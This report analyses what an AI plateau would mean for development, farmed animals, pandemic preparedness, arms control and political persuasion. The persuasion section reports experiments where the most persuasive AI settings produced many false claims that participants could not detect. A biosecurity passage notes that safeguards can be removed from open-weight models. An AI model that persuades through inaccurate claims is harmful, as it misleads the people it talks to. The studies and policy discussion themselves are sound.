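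The best measured results come from much simpler tools. In a randomised trial in Ghana, property tax collectors with tablets that helped them find buildings delivered 27% more bills than colleagues without them and collected about twice as much money. The tablets did not use recent AI. In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits and a risk-scoring formula chose the other half. The audits chosen by the formula uncovered far less evasion, partly because the inspectors knew things about local firms that weren't in the data.

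During the Covid pandemic, Togo used machine learning on phone records to find poor people for emergency payments. This method missed 4% to 21% fewer of the poorest people than choosing by location would have, but more than a full household register would have. Mistakes can be serious, as in Telangana, where a system that matched government records to detect ineligible households wrongly denied thousands of people subsidised food.

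AI can check a permit application in minutes, but that may not help if an official wants a bribe to sign it. In Bangladesh, researchers sent officials and their supervisors scorecards showing how quickly the officials processed changes to land records. Processing became somewhat faster, but bribes didn't fall. Kenyan courts had more success with one-page reports on why hearings were postponed. Where a local committee also saw the report, judges had a reason to act on it, and postponements fell by about a fifth.

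Late-2026 models could help most where a government wants to act but lacks specialists. For example, a finance ministry with three tax lawyers could use AI to review a mining contract that a multinational's fifty lawyers drafted. The ministry could gain a lot of revenue, but nobody has yet measured such a gain.

### The call centre route to growth

India and the Philippines earn a lot of foreign currency by answering calls, processing claims and writing software for firms in rich countries. AI could make it harder for other poor countries to do the same. Suppose a US bank employs 1,000 people at $40,000 a year each and could hire people abroad for $10,000. Moving the work would save $30 million a year. If AI lets 500 people do the same work, moving it would save only $15 million, which may no longer justify the cost of managing an overseas office.

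The earlier figures show falling call centre employment worldwide but continued growth in the Philippines, so the evidence doesn't show a collapse in call centre work so far. The countries most at risk may be those that haven't built such an industry yet, since they have no existing clients or experienced managers. AI could also help these countries, for example by letting workers with weak English serve English-speaking customers.

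Call centres and software firms also employ a small share of workers even where they are most successful, roughly 1% in India and less than 4% in the Philippines. South Korea and China grew mainly through factories, which the AI of late 2026 threatens much less. But the economist Dani Rodrik has long argued that modern factories need too few workers for today's poor countries to repeat that success. If he is right, losing service exports would matter more.

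### Would a plateau help poorer countries catch up?

The hopeful argument is that a plateau would give everyone access to the best AI. Competition would push down prices, which can fall quickly. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold in two years. Open-weight models would catch up with the best models once those stopped improving, and governments could run them on their own servers and train them further on local languages.

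But AI is often already the cheapest part of a programme. Copilot was free in the Nigerian trial, so cheaper AI wouldn't have reduced the cost of $48 per pupil. Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still have no electricity at home.

Poorer countries also have less office work for AI to speed up. The International Labour Organization estimates that generative AI could affect 34% of jobs in high-income countries but only 11% in low-income ones. In the middle case of the earlier growth illustration, AI affects 30% of tasks in a rich country. Scaling that down by the same ratio gives about 10% in a poor one:

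rich country: 0.30 × 0.9 × 0.35 ≈ 9%

poor country: 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.35 ≈ 3%

Both countries gain, but the gap between them widens by about 6%. A poor country that grows two percentage points faster than rich ones would make up the difference in three years, so other causes of growth matter much more.

The gap wouldn't widen if each use of AI were worth about three times as much in the poor country. That is possible where people would otherwise have no adviser, but the Kenyan trial gives little support for it.

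The greater advantage of a plateau may be the time it gives education ministries, which can take years to approve a textbook and train teachers to use it. Like firms, they could plan around stable tools, and follow pupils long enough to find out whether the gains last.

### Education, farming, the state and growth

AI would make some secondary education cheaper, mainly in schools that already have computers and teachers willing to supervise. It would do less for younger children, who need help most. Angrist and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of ten-year-olds in low-income countries can't read with comprehension. An AI tutor that communicates in writing is little use to these children. Tutors that speak local languages well could change this, but the trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone didn't test them.

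Farm productivity would rise modestly and fairly soon. Weather forecasts are the most promising use of AI, because they are cheap to send and many farmers can act on them without further help. Larger gains would still depend on credit, irrigation and better seed.

State capacity would change little by default. AI would make it cheaper for governments to collect taxes fairly or clear court backlogs if they already want to, but those that profit from delay could leave the tools unused. Changing their priorities would take political reform.

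Long-run growth would speed up slightly at best. De Simone and colleagues estimate that the English gains in Nigeria would raise wages by 14%, but the more common assumption that income rises 20% per standard deviation in test scores implies about 5%. If every school leaver from 2027 earned 5% more, about half the workforce would have benefited after twenty years, and average wages would be about 2.5% higher. Even this increase depends on the learning gains lasting into adulthood and AI tutoring reaching every school. For countries that had planned to grow through call centres, lost exports could easily outweigh the increase in wages.

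## What would change for farmed animals?

If AI plateaued at this level, it would make meat substitutes cheaper to develop and campaigners more productive, but it would also make animals cheaper to raise. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about nine in ten of them chickens. Most of these animals live in factory farms, which keep large numbers of them indoors with little space. Meat companies can buy the same AI tools as their critics and have far more money to spend on them.

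### The cost of growing meat from cells

Cultivated meat is grown from animal cells in a steel tank. The tank contains growth medium, a liquid with sugar, amino acids, vitamins and growth factors, which are proteins that stimulate cells to divide. The main costs are this medium, the equipment, and the energy to cool and clean the equipment.

Brenner, Lindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding cultured meat manufacturing*, modelled a plant whose largest tank holds 20,000 litres. A batch takes about 31 days and yields roughly 2,000 kg of cells, similar to minced meat. That works out at ten litres of medium per kilogram. The general formula is:

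medium cost per kg = price per litre × 1,000 ÷ grams of cells per litre

| Grams of cells per litre | Cost per kg at €0.20 a litre | Cost per kg at €1 a litre |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €2 | €10 |
| 55 | €3.60 | €18 |
| 33 | €6 | €30 |

In 2021 the engineering consultant David Humbird concluded that growth medium for cultivated meat could not realistically cost less than $1 a litre, according to Protein Report's *The Case for Cultured Meat Has Changed*. The consultancy Arthur D Little now puts the price close to €0.20 a litre and the average cell density at 55 to 100 grams per litre, according to FoodNavigator's *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (2026).

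The bottom row of the table allows for a possible error. In Protein Production Technology's *New techno-economic analysis finds cell density and accurate biomass modeling key* (2026), Elliot Swartz, a scientist at the Good Food Institute (GFI), which promotes alternatives to meat, warns that most cost models have probably overestimated the mass of cells by a factor of about three.

Estimates of the full cost vary widely. The Unjournal's *TEA Comparison*, a largely AI-generated guide to published studies, lists $37 per kilogram for Humbird's main case and $13.75 for a 2024 study of chicken cells. Its own tentative central range for chicken cells around 2036 is $18 to $35. Arthur D Little is much more optimistic, calling a price below €10 "scheduled".

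Even at €10 a kilogram, cultivated meat would be too expensive for most of the market. In February 2026, EU prices per kilogram were €7.60 for beef, €2.92 for chicken and €1.50 for pork. Cultivated meat could therefore compete with beef long before it competed with chicken. That order matters for animals because it takes about 600 birds to produce a tonne of chicken, but only about four cattle to produce a tonne of beef.

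### What AI can do for substitutes

AI is well suited to finding cheaper growth media because there are very many possible recipes and each test takes only days. In 2022, Zachary Cosenza and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, used machine learning to adjust 14 ingredients in a medium for mouse muscle cells. Their recipe grew 181% more cells than a common commercial medium at a similar cost, and finding it took 38% fewer experiments than an efficient conventional method. But cells in a 20,000-litre tank are much harder to supply with oxygen than cells in a laboratory dish.

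The French firm Gourmey and its partner DeepLife have begun similar work, using an AI model of growing cells to run thousands of virtual experiments on feed and tank conditions. *Nutritional, Ethical and Ecological Aspects of Cultured Meat* reports that if growth medium cost about 20 cents a litre, cultured meat could be produced for $3.43 a pound, or about $7.60 per kilogram. That figure is a projection, and *Feeding the Future*, another recent review, describes AI-assisted process design as still at the stage of early demonstrations.

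Culture medium makes up around half or more of running costs in some scenarios, according to *MuSC cultivation for cultured meat production*. If AI halved the cost of the medium and changed nothing else, running costs in those scenarios would fall by about a quarter or more.

AI can improve the production schedule for cultivated meat, but companies would still have to build the factories and their cooling systems. If the largest tank in Brenner and colleagues' plant finished a batch every week, it would produce about 100 tonnes a year. Replacing 1% of the world's meat would take about 35,000 such tanks. Brenner and colleagues also found that preparing the growth medium, cleaning, cooling and growing enough cells to fill the tank become major bottlenecks at this scale.

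Money is scarce too. Investment in cultivated meat and seafood fell from $144 million in 2024 to $73.9 million in 2025, according to Good Food Institute's *State of the Industry*. CTech's *After over $390 million in funding, Believer Meats abruptly shuts down* reports that the company had raised more than $390 million and left more than $34 million in unpaid construction bills when it closed. It had just finished its American factory and cleared major hurdles to selling its chicken in the US, according to Food Processing's *Believer Meats Shuts Down Operations* (2025).

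According to an article from the Institute of Food Technologists, the problem was a bad period for financing, not the technology. This has some support, since a rival, Upside Foods, has shown interest in buying Believer Meats' empty factory (Harvey, *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*, 2026). But suppliers won't cut the price of growth medium until they see firm orders, and producers won't place those orders until the price falls. AI doesn't solve this problem, which Clément Santander of Arthur D Little calls harder than any bioreactor.

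Fermented proteins come from microbes. Some producers grow fungi and sell the whole mass as food, while others alter yeast to make a single protein, such as a milk protein, and then purify it. Microbes grow faster than animal cells and live on cheap sugar, so tanks and purification account for more of the cost. AI can help design strains that make more protein. But these companies also face technical and regulatory obstacles and falling investment, according to Good Food Institute's *Fermentation for meat, seafood, eggs, dairy, and ingredients* (2026).

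Plant-based meat is the easiest to make, and its main problem is that many people don't like it enough. In the United States it cost 76% more than meat on average in 2025, but plant-based beef cost only 8% more than beef (Green Queen, *Global Sales of Plant-Based Food Grew by 3% in 2025*). AI can suggest combinations of ingredients, and a tasting panel can judge them within days, so recipes should improve. Better recipes may not be enough, though. Just Food reports that sales volumes of plant-based meat fell by 10.7% in the Netherlands and 9.4% in the UK, and that GFI considers low prices important but insufficient. Worldwide, sales rose by 8% in value to $6.6 billion in 2025, according to AgFunderNews' *US alt-meat slump continues, but plant protein gains traction in beverages*.

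### Sensors and cameras on farms

Precision livestock farming uses cameras, microphones, other sensors and software to monitor animals around the clock. A microphone can detect coughing in a pig barn, a collar can record how much a cow walks, and a camera can estimate how fast chickens are growing.

These tools could spare animals a lot of pain. A British study published in 2003 found that dairy farmers had noticed only about a quarter of their lame cows. But few of the products have passed independent tests. In 2021, Yaneth Gómez and colleagues found 83 monitoring technologies on sale for pigs. Only 5% had been tested on animals other than those used to develop them. Even those tests mostly show whether a device measures something correctly, not whether the animals end up better off.

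Whether a sensor alert helps an animal depends largely on how much money the animal is worth. A farmer will usually treat a lame dairy cow, because the cow may produce milk for years. A broiler, a chicken raised for meat, sells for a few euros, so calling a vet for one sick bird makes no financial sense. Sensors can still help chickens when a problem affects the whole shed, such as overheating or bad air.

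Better monitoring could also let farmers keep more animals in the same space. EU law normally limits broiler farms to 33 kg of live birds per square metre. It allows 39 kg if the farm keeps heat, humidity and harmful gases within set limits, and 42 kg if recent flocks also had low death rates. A farmer who used sensors to meet all these conditions could legally keep 27% more birds in the same shed. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens.

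The evidence on labour is better. A 2007 study of Dutch dairy farms found that those with milking robots used 29% less labour than those without. Automation also makes very large farms easier to run. In Ezhou, China, a company raises pigs in a 26-storey building that has automated feeding and was designed to produce over a million pigs a year.

Precision farming therefore seems mainly to cut labour and disease costs, improving welfare where healthier animals bring in more money. Lower costs also make it harder for substitutes to compete. If monitoring made chicken 5% cheaper to produce, the price cultivated chicken has to match would fall from €2.92 to about €2.77.

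Laws can change what farmers and their suppliers find profitable. Germany banned the routine killing of newly hatched male chicks in 2022, and hatcheries turned to machines that identify a chick's sex inside the egg. Some of these machines shine light through the shell and use software to interpret the result. Without the ban, few hatcheries would have had a reason to buy the machines.

### What AI does for campaigners

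With AI, an animal charity needs far less staff time for desk work. Suppose a group tracks 3,000 company pledges and spends two hours a year on each, for a total of 6,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. If a model read the company reports and staff spent ten minutes per pledge checking the results, the work would take them 500 hours. Models can also summarise research, draft legal complaints and translate campaign material for small groups abroad.

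But company reports don't show what happens inside a barn. Officials inspected fewer than 3% of British farms a year around 2020, according to the Animal Law Foundation. AI could make inspection cheaper where cameras already exist, as in English slaughterhouses, which have had to install them since 2018. Software can pick out the few minutes of footage that a person should watch, but somebody with the power to punish the company still has to see it and act on it.

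A shortage of staff time is also unlikely to explain large defeats at the ballot box. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming, and in 2024 about 85% of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms. About 63% of California voters had earlier approved a narrower measure, Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. Voters seem much more willing to set minimum standards than to close farms, and better leaflets probably won't change that. The industry can also use AI to answer the campaigners.

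### Pledges and bans

Company pledges and state laws raised the share of American laying hens kept outside cages from about 6% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal charities, reported in 2024 that companies had met 89% of the cage-free pledges due by 2023. But some of the largest buyers have weakened their pledges. In 2022 the American grocer Kroger replaced its promise of 100% cage-free eggs by 2025 with a target of about 70% by 2030. Because Kroger announced the change itself, better monitoring would not have helped campaigners, who needed to put more pressure on the company.

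Animal welfare laws also face lawsuits. The meat company Triumph Foods is still challenging Proposition 12, although a court dismissed most of its claims (Neeley, *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*, 2026). The federal government is suing over California's egg rules, and a judge has refused to dismiss the case (Law360, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*).

Eight American states, home to more than a fifth of Americans, now ban the sale of cultivated meat. They are Alabama, Florida, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, South Dakota and Texas (Stone, Christopherson and Whitest, *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*, 2026). The bans in Indiana and Texas expire in 2027, and South Dakota's expires in 2031. As of 2026, 23 states regulate the labels of alternative proteins (RFD-TV, *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States*). Italy has a national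 ban on cultivated meat, but it could go on sale in the UK in 2027 (Species Unite, *Another US state bans cultivated meat*).

Courts have so far done little to stop these bans. Upside Foods argued that federal poultry law overrides Florida's ban, but in March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it (National Agricultural Law Center, *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat*). The law firm Duane Morris concludes in *Lab-Grown Meat Meets the Supremacy Clause* that federal approval doesn't guarantee access to every state, and that a complete ban is more likely to survive in court than a rule about how a factory operates.

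The bans affect a market that barely exists. Swartz told Aberdeen Insider (*Lab-grown meat could still be a long way from widespread availability*) that the only cultivated product on sale in the United States was a salmon served at four restaurants. He does not expect any cultivated product to be sold in supermarkets nationwide within five years.

### Could cheap substitutes end factory farming?

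Very cheap substitutes might remove some of the cultural and political obstacles that Clatterbuck and arvomm described. If a substitute tasted the same as chicken and cost half as much, fast-food chains and school canteens would have an obvious reason to switch. Fewer people would then depend on animal farming for a living, and fewer would see a law against cages as a threat to the food they eat.

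Getting to that price is difficult. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts costs by 15%. Going from $20 to $5 per kilogram would then take between eight and nine doublings, which means total production would have to grow more than 350-fold. Somebody has to buy or subsidise the expensive early meat. Bans drive away buyers and investors during this period, before a low price can change people's minds. If the early products also taste worse than conventional meat, investors have even less reason to pay for the next factory.

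Meat substitutes cheaper than ordinary meat would probably change habits and politics, and bans in a few states can't stop companies from gaining experience in Singapore or Australia. But the late-2026 AI models seem unlikely to make cultivated chicken cheaper than ordinary chicken without a lot of long-term investment, so relying on technology alone is a poor strategy if AI plateaus.

### What survives from a 2025 review

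In July 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who both work mainly on AI, published a short review of what transformative AI would mean for animal welfare. They spent about three days on it and described their conclusions as best guesses. Their main advice was to heavily discount ordinary work that would take more than ten years to help animals, because AI may change the world first. They suggested that treating such work as worthless might be a usable rough rule.

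The conclusion about farmed animals changes most if AI plateaus. A reform that starts to help animals after 15 years keeps only 21% of its value if it has a 10% chance each year of becoming irrelevant, but 74% if that chance is 2%. One analysis of campaigns in Poland assumed that company pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years, and Vaintrob and West's rough adjustment for AI cut this to nine. Without transformative AI, the longer figure is more reasonable, although wars, recessions and changes of government can still undo a reform.

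Vaintrob and West also doubted that farmed animals would matter much in the long run, because they expected some new technology to replace the animals as tractors replaced oxen. Present AI gives little reason to expect that soon. Vaintrob and West were sceptical of campaigns against harmful precision farming, partly because such campaigns take years to succeed. A plateau would largely remove that objection, but it wouldn't change the fact that they had found no specific project that looked promising.

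Making today's AI models care more about animals might achieve little if later models are very different. On a plateau, people would keep using models much like today's for years, so the models' attitudes would matter somewhat more. Even so, a farmer who competes on price will usually follow the market rather than a chatbot's opinion.

Two of their recommendations would still be good advice on a plateau. Charities should use AI for their ordinary work, and they should oppose laws that could keep factory farming going after demand falls, such as requirements that governments buy surplus animal products. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* would be much less useful, because its argument depends on transformative AI being close.

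### Protein research, farm practice and law

Protein research would get faster and somewhat cheaper. The first gains would probably come in beef, minced products and blends of plant ingredients and animal cells, and these would spare relatively few animals. A government or donor could do more by promising to buy cultivated meat, or by paying for shared factories, than by funding another AI model to design growth media. Guaranteed orders would give suppliers a reason to lower their prices.

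Farm practice would change sooner, because companies already sell sensors for monitoring animals and farmers save money by using them. Cows would probably benefit from earlier treatment. The effect on chickens could easily be negative, since cheaper production means more birds and farmers can cite better monitoring to justify tighter stocking. Advocates could try to get welfare measures such as lameness included in the monitoring software's targets, and to stop regulators from accepting sensor data as a reason to allow more crowding.

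Legal work would get the least direct help from AI, but a plateau would make it more worthwhile, because a ban on cages could protect hens for decades. Laws that favor the industry could last just as long, so it would also matter more to repeal bans on cultivated meat or let the temporary ones expire.

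## What would change for pandemic protection, arms control and political reform?

If AI plateaued, it would help health agencies spot outbreaks and design vaccines sooner, but it would also keep giving some help to people who want to cause an outbreak. It would do little for nuclear arms control. Political reformers and their opponents would both get a powerful new way to persuade people.

### What an Ebola outbreak shows about delay

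The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how much time can be lost in an emergency before the virus is identified. The cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus behind most earlier Ebola outbreaks. Associated Press' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that the outbreak began in February and that some early cases were misdiagnosed as malaria and typhoid. The first Ebola tests came back negative because they targeted the more common virus, according to Insurance Journal's *Ebola's Silent Spread in Congo Exposes Surveillance Gaps* (2026). Further analysis identified Bundibugyo on May 14.

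| 2026 | Event | Days since the virus was identified |
|---|---|---|
| February | Outbreak begins | About three months before |
| May 14 | Laboratory identifies the virus | 0 |
| July 23 | First safety trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine is recruiting | 70 |
| October | Trial in Congo starts testing an existing vaccine against the commoner virus | About 140 to 170 |
| November 30 | First Bundibugyo vaccine joins that trial | 200 |

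By November 30, Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases of Bundibugyo ebolavirus and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). CEPI funds vaccines against epidemic diseases and wants new ones to be ready for a first authorisation and mass production within 100 days of someone recognising a dangerous new virus. After 200 days, the Bundibugyo vaccine was only starting the trial of whether it works.

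Designing the vaccine was one of the faster steps. Scientists at Oxford took the harmless carrier virus from their Covid vaccine and added genetic instructions for a Bundibugyo protein. By July the Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses, according to Gavi's *The world's first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026). Cullinan (2026) reports in *Gavi Deals Secures Access To Ebola Bundibugyo Candidate Vaccine* that Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has since provisionally secured up to 1.5 million doses in case the trial succeeds.

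The most avoidable delay came before the outbreak. Scientists have known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007, but it had caused only two outbreaks before this one, so they worked on vaccines against the more common Ebola virus (Gavi, *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?*, 2026). A funder could have paid for the safety trials years ago, without any help from AI.

### Finding the next outbreak sooner

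Early detection matters so much because outbreaks grow exponentially:

cases when found = cases at the start × 2^(weeks undetected ÷ weeks per doubling)

If cases double every three weeks, an outbreak that goes unnoticed for twelve weeks grows 16-fold. Finding it after six weeks limits the growth to fourfold. In *From pandemic to preparedness*, Lucera (2026) points out that CEPI's 100 days start only after someone has detected and characterised the threat, so the three months lost in Congo don't count against the target.

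An ordinary test looks for one or a few viruses. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a virus nobody was looking for. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes an American early-warning system in which AI models analyse billions of these readings a day, and argues that falling sequencing costs have made this feasible.

SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit, already runs a smaller version, sequencing wastewater from American cities and nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston. Its software flags suspicious fragments of genetic code for experts to check, but the number of flags had begun to overwhelm them. Frontier AI models now handle the clear cases, cutting the experts' workload by about 80%. The programme once found measles in wastewater from an area of more than a million people when only one person there was infected. SecureBio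 doesn't yet know how many cases it misses.

Even with that help, its fastest alert came seven days after the sample was taken. SecureBio sees a way to cut this to five days, and eventually to three with much more investment, but it is still raising the money. Better AI would not speed this up much, because somebody still has to collect the sample, send it to a laboratory and run the sequencing machine.

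Wastewater monitoring would also have been little use in the parts of eastern Congo that have no sewers. Clinics there would have to take blood from patients who seem to have malaria and send it through a conflict zone to a sequencing laboratory. AI could help a nurse notice that several patients with "typhoid" are bleeding or have attended the same funeral. That might have saved weeks, though nobody has tested this use of AI in an Ebola outbreak.

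### Vaccines and drugs

CEPI wants to prepare for whole families of viruses. Its *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* describes using AI to design vaccine components for H5N1 bird flu and other viruses before they cause a pandemic, so that scientists could create a vaccine against a new strain within days.

Designing vaccines faster would save little time. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first Covid vaccine took 326 days, so instant design would have saved less than 1% of that time. AI could help more by improving the design, for example with a component that protects against many related strains, because one failed trial can delay a vaccine by months.

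Removing the other delays would save many lives. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites modelling in which making Covid vaccines available within 100 days would have prevented more than 8.3 million deaths, or about 37,000 for each of the 226 days saved.

For the same study, the team interviewed health and defence officials and ran an international exercise with them. It concluded that the main barriers to a fast response are often operational, not technical. Much of what is needed already exists, but governments haven't funded it properly, connected it or practised using it. The report recommends that governments agree in advance who will pay for trials and for doses made before anyone knows whether a vaccine works. It also recommends that regulators agree to shorten their reviews once one trusted authority has given emergency approval. AI could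 draft these agreements quickly, but finance ministers would still have to accept the risk of paying for a vaccine that fails.

Factory capacity is another limit. Samsung Biologics has agreed to prepare a process that could supply up to 50 million doses in a future pandemic, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI's regional vaccine manufacturing strategy*. That would be one dose for about 0.6% of the world's population. AI can reduce failed batches and help engineers adapt a production line, but a country without one has to build it first.

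Drugs could reach patients before a vaccine does. AI can search for compounds that act on a whole virus family, but these drugs, like new antibiotics, would have few buyers until an emergency comes. Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* notes persistent gaps in antiviral research.

### Protective equipment and indoor air

Masks and clean air work against almost any airborne virus, including one that nobody has identified, but few people advocate for them. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues list protective equipment among the capabilities that no institution is clearly responsible for. In early 2020, the American government had stockpiled only about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks it thought a severe pandemic would require. Reusable respirators would help, since they last for years and each can replace hundreds of disposable masks. Equipping ten million essential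 workers at $30 each would cost $300 million, and AI has very little effect on that cost.

Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light all reduce the amount of virus that people breathe in. A standard model of infection indoors is:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose)

The dose of virus a person inhales is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If a pupil has a 20% chance of catching a virus during a day in a classroom, doubling the clean air lowers the chance to about 11%, and quadrupling it lowers the chance to about 5%. Software can save electricity by running fans only when a room is full, but most of the cost is equipment and installation. A plateau strengthens the case for improving ventilation because the benefits arrive slowly. Owners replace ventilation systems every few decades, so a stricter building code adopted in 2027 would do most of its good in the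 2040s and 2050s.

### Help for people who want to cause harm

The same models that help vaccine designers could help someone start an outbreak, by explaining technical papers and suggesting why an experiment failed. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so the physical steps that slow vaccine development also protect the public. But AI probably increases the number of people who could start an outbreak, and a single success would be enough to do harm.

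Developers try to prevent this with safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos. This seems sensible, because a filter that blocks attackers also blocks some legitimate scientists. But it isn't a complete solution. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

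Open-weight models are harder to control, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. The best of them are some months behind the leading closed models. While AI keeps improving, this lag gives governments some warning of what will soon be freely available. On a plateau, open models would catch up, and everything the late-2026 models can do might eventually be available without safeguards. Developers could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data, but this would only work if all of them did it.

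The risk would also accumulate. If AI added 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic, the added chance over twenty years would be nearly 10%. The 0.5 figure is only an illustration, since nobody can estimate the true one well. But a plateau would also give defenders years to prepare before a much stronger model arrived. In that time, governments could require every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders and customers, and could close gaps in the screening. Safeguards on chatbots are best seen as a way to delay misuse until controls like these are in place.

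### Why AI does little for nuclear disarmament

Arms control has mostly failed in recent years because of problems that better analysis can't fix. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Both countries knew how to count each other's missiles, but they no longer agreed to let inspectors in.

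The treaty banning nuclear tests is an even clearer case. Its global network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, so verification works well. Yet the treaty has never come into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval required 67 votes in favour, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. AI could make the sensors somewhat better at telling a small explosion from an earthquake, but this would probably not change many senators' votes.

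AI could help arms control verification most by searching satellite images. In 2021, researchers in California found about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert by looking through commercial images. Software could search the whole country every week and flag new digging for people to check. A small state or a charity could then do work that once required an intelligence agency. But satellite images can't show whether a silo contains a missile, or how many warheads the missile carries. Finding the silos also didn't bring China into arms talks.

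### Warning systems, decision time and submarines

In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. AI that combines data from many sensors might avoid such errors. But it would have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, and most alarms from even a very good system would be false because attacks are so rare.

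Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a system that never misses an attack raises a false alarm once every 10,000 days. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the share would rise to about 9%, but about ten in every eleven alarms would still be false. Officers who had learned to trust the system might also be less willing than Petrov to doubt it.

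Time pressure makes this worse. A missile launched from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take half that or less. Faster analysis could give a leader a few more minutes to think. It could also tempt governments to shorten the whole process, particularly if they believed a rival had already done so. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is useful, but a leader with four minutes to accept or reject an AI's recommendation may have little real control.

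A country whose submarines are hard to find can expect them to survive a surprise attack, so it has less reason to launch its missiles on an uncertain warning. Some strategists fear that AI will make submarines easy to find, because it can pick out faint sounds and other traces in huge amounts of sensor data.

Present models seem unlikely to let an attacker track a rival's submarines well enough for a first strike. A submarine moving at 10 km an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 11,000 square kilometres six hours after its last detection, and about 180,000 after a day. An attacker would need sensors across whole oceans and would have to track nearly every submarine at once. If there were ten at sea and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of tracking each one, it would have about a 35% chance of tracking them all. Countries with only one or two submarines on patrol have more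 reason to worry. A plateau would also give rivals decades to build the sensors, so the risk could grow even if the software stayed the same.

### How well AI persuades people

Political reform and changes in moral outlook depend on persuading people, which AI now does very well, at least for a while. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models that tried to move them towards a particular view. Participants rated their agreement with that view from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted average agreement by about 10 points, 41% more than a written message from the same model.

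The most persuasive approach was to supply a lot of facts. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive settings also produced more false claims. Combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching vanished. AI seems to win because it can fit far more checkable claims into a conversation, about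 37 compared with roughly five for a coached debater. Participants mostly couldn't tell the true claims from the false ones, so an honest campaign can't count on the facts to give it an advantage.

Most of the effect fades. The next table compares the results, including those of an experiment on AI mediation that is described below.

| Experiment | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
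| GPT-4o conversation (2025) | About 10 points | 36% to 42% of it left after a month |
| AI conversation (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Human persuaders (2026) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, which could be zero |
| AI appeal for a charity (2026) | 21p more donated out of £1 | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
| AI mediation in small groups (2024) | Agreement up by about 8 points | Not measured |

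A lasting shift of 1.9 points from a single chat is impressive, but the participants were paid, and the conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters will give a campaign that much time. Suppose a reform group gets 20,000 of a million voters to have such a conversation, and each point of agreement adds a point of support at the polls. The group would gain about 2,600 votes if the vote were held that day, and about 380 if it were held most of a year later. AI persuasion is therefore better suited to the last week of a campaign than to slowly changing values.

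For comparison, Gallup found that US support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, about 1.6 points a year. Much of that change came from people learning that a friend or relative was gay, and from younger generations replacing older ones. If the effects of AI conversations added up year after year, they could in principle match that pace, but no experiment has tested this.

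### A tool that every side can use

A plateau wouldn't stop AI from becoming more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, training with ten times as much computing power increased persuasiveness by only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Extra training also made a small open model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Campaigns could therefore keep improving their tools for years, and developers couldn't restrict those tools to responsible users.

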